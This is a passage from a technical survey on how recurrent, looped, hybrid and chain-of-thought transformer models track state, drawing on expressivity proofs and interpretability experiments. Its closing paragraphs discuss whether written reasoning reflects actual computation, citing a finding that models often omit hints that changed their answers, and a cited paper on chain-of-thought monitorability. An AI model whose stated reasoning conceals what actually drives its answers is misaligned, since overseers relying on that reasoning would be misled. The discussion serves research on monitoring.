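Similar disagreements occur throughout this area. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) try to resolve them by stating exactly how each model does its arithmetic. They consider it an open question which assumptions best describe the models people use in practice.

Extracting an automaton from a trained network would avoid some of these assumptions, because it tests the network as it runs. Linear recurrent networks look like good candidates. Grazzi and colleagues even define what a successful extraction would have to find, namely a function $g$ that assigns a machine state to every reachable $H$ and satisfies

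$$\delta(g(H), \sigma) = g\big(A(\sigma) H + B(\sigma)\big)$$

Under this definition, labelling the network's state and then applying the machine's transition gives the same result as updating the network and then labelling its new state. They use the definition to prove theorems, not to analyse trained models. Published extraction work seems to cover ordinary recurrent networks and transformers, but not Mamba or DeltaNet. An extraction would have to combine the states of all the layers, since one layer's state does not determine what the layers above it will do.

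### Looped and hybrid designs

A looped language model passes its vectors through the same stack of layers several times. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the usual version, in which $L$ layers repeated $T$ times give an effective depth of $LT$ without additional weights. Unlike an ordinary transformer, such a model repeats a single function. But it repeats it through depth rather than along the string, and each loop passes on a vector for every position, so the number of vectors still grows with the length of the input.

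*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that if a circuit can compute one pass, a circuit $r$ times as deep can compute $r$ passes. A model with a fixed number of loops therefore stays within TC0. Going beyond TC0 requires the number of loops to grow with the input, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

Training such models to track state has worked less well than the theory might suggest. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, a looped transformer stayed accurate on somewhat longer sequences than a standard transformer, but it failed to learn the longest ones.

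Hybrid models combine attention layers with linear recurrent layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) illustrates the benefit with state-based recall, a task in which a model must track a changing position and then look up the item stored there. The text might list the contents of five numbered drawers, describe a long series of shuffles that move a ball among positions 1 to 5, and ask what is in the drawer whose number matches the ball's final position. A recurrent layer can follow the ball, and an attention layer can then find the drawer. The paper proves, under standard conjectures, that hybrids can solve this task at every length but that neither transformers nor linear recurrent networks can do so alone.

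The gain comes from combining the two abilities. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* points out that adding attention to the most expressive linear recurrent networks does not expand the range of state-tracking tasks they can represent, because they can already represent every finite-state machine.

The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of tasks with up to 64,000 state changes. Among models trained directly on the tasks, those with recurrent layers handled sequences much longer than those in training when the task required only memory cells and counters, but they had limited success with arbitrary swaps. Transformers didn't generalise to longer sequences even when each variable received a value only once.

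Models trained on ordinary text did much worse. The open models in the study, which included hybrids, did well when each variable kept its first value, but lost accuracy when values changed and failed completely on arbitrary swaps. Leading proprietary models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families could also handle changing values, but on tasks with counters or swaps their accuracy fell sharply as the tasks got longer, and almost to zero on the hardest ones. So a hybrid that can represent a state machine won't necessarily learn to use one from ordinary training.

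### Writing the state down

A standard transformer can also become recurrent by writing its intermediate results and reading them back. For parity, it writes the running answer after each symbol:

| Step | Symbol to read | Last answer written | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (none, so even) | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 3 | 1 | odd | even |
| 4 | 1 | even | odd |

Each row is one transition of the parity machine, and the state passes from row to row as a word in the text. The network needs only enough layers to find the next symbol and apply one transition, however long the string is. This is slower, because the network must run once per symbol.

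In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the transformers that handled longer strings solved parity and nested brackets by writing down the states, with an added bias that makes attention favour recent positions. They also stayed perfectly accurate on parity strings with unusual numbers of ones, where the standard transformers had failed. Writing down the states seems to have replaced the fragile count with a step-by-step method.

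*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* examined how a transformer that writes out its reasoning steps works internally. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on the three 60-state tasks that Merrill and colleagues had used. The model reads a sequence of moves, then writes the state after each one. It learned sequences with 100 times as many moves as it had layers.

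The model also passed a test for shortcuts. The researchers divided the possible moves into groups and trained the model on sequences that each used moves from only one group. It then had perfect accuracy on sequences that mixed the groups. A model that relied on patterns in the list of moves would probably have failed, because it had never seen these combinations.

Activation patching showed that feed-forward layers do most of the computation. The first one processes the current move, and the last few determine the next state. The 60 moves and 60 previous states form 3,600 combinations, and 60 of these lead to each new state. For each neuron, the researchers took the 60 combinations where its activation was most useful and checked how many led to the same state.

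By this measure, they could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, compared with 79.6% in the layer below and 38.7% in the one below that. These figures overstate the match, because a neuron qualified if as few as 12 of its 60 combinations led to the right state, though only one would be expected by chance. More impressively, about 15.5% of the last layer's neurons matched a state perfectly.

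The neurons correspond closely to states of the automaton, but their activity corresponds to the state the model is about to write. Any network that writes the right state must have something near its output that favours the right word. To find out how the model carries the state from one step to the next, we need to know what it does when the written state is wrong.

### What the written steps carry

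The researchers tested this by inserting errors into the written states. The model's next answer was still almost always correct when the error was in an earlier state, but accuracy fell to 0.017 when it was in the most recent one. This is strong evidence that the model works from the last written state and doesn't recompute the answer from the list of moves. A better test would count how often the wrong answer was the one that follows from the false state.

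They then trained a model on sequences that already contained such errors. Its accuracy after a wrong state was 0.896, because it had learned to retrieve the correct state through attention. The network had computed that state internally one position earlier, even though the text then showed a different one. When the researchers blocked that position in the last layer, the score of a probe for the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. Blocking it had little effect in the model trained without errors.

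On sequences without errors, the two models write the same text, and the same state machine describes both. One model carries the state only in the word it writes, while the other can also carry it through its key-value cache.

A third model learned from examples that left out some of the intermediate states. At a single position, probes could read the next three states, with later states appearing in higher layers. Removing the first of these states also removed the second, which suggests that the model performs several transitions in consecutive layers. Li and colleagues looked for this sequential method in models that don't write their steps, but didn't find it. This model uses it for only about three transitions at a time and relies on the written states for the rest.

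Writing the steps down didn't solve the problem of longer sequences. The model learned from sequences of up to 20 moves, and its accuracy on complete sequences then fell quickly:

| Number of moves | Transformer with written steps | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 100% |
| 21 | 98.3% | 100% |
| 22 | 86.8% | 100% |
| 23 | 52.7% | 100% |
| 24 | 24% | 100% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 100% |

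A two-column rule for the next state doesn't predict this failure. The model may fail because it must find the right move in an increasingly long list before it can apply the rule. The bias towards recent positions that Liu and colleagues used may have helped their models find the move, although their tasks were also easier.

Ordinary text can play a similar role even when no one has trained the model to write states. In a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found groups of features that resemble small automata. One feature responds to capital letters in names such as MAX_VALUE and makes an underscore more likely. The underscore activates a second feature, which makes further capital letters more likely. The two features have no direct connection inside the network and are linked only because the model reads the token it has just produced.

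For a written step to be the only link between two stages of a computation, the network must therefore ignore everything else it could read. In a large language model, every position can also attend to the original question and to the internal vectors computed for all the earlier steps. The model could get its answer by counting the ones in a string, then write a list of running parities that it didn't use.

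Studies have reached different conclusions about how well written reasoning reflects what large models compute. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models often didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer. Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that written reasoning is much more informative when the task is too difficult for the model to do without it. Both findings could hold for parity, because a large model might not need written steps for a string of ten symbols but would probably depend on them for one of several thousand.
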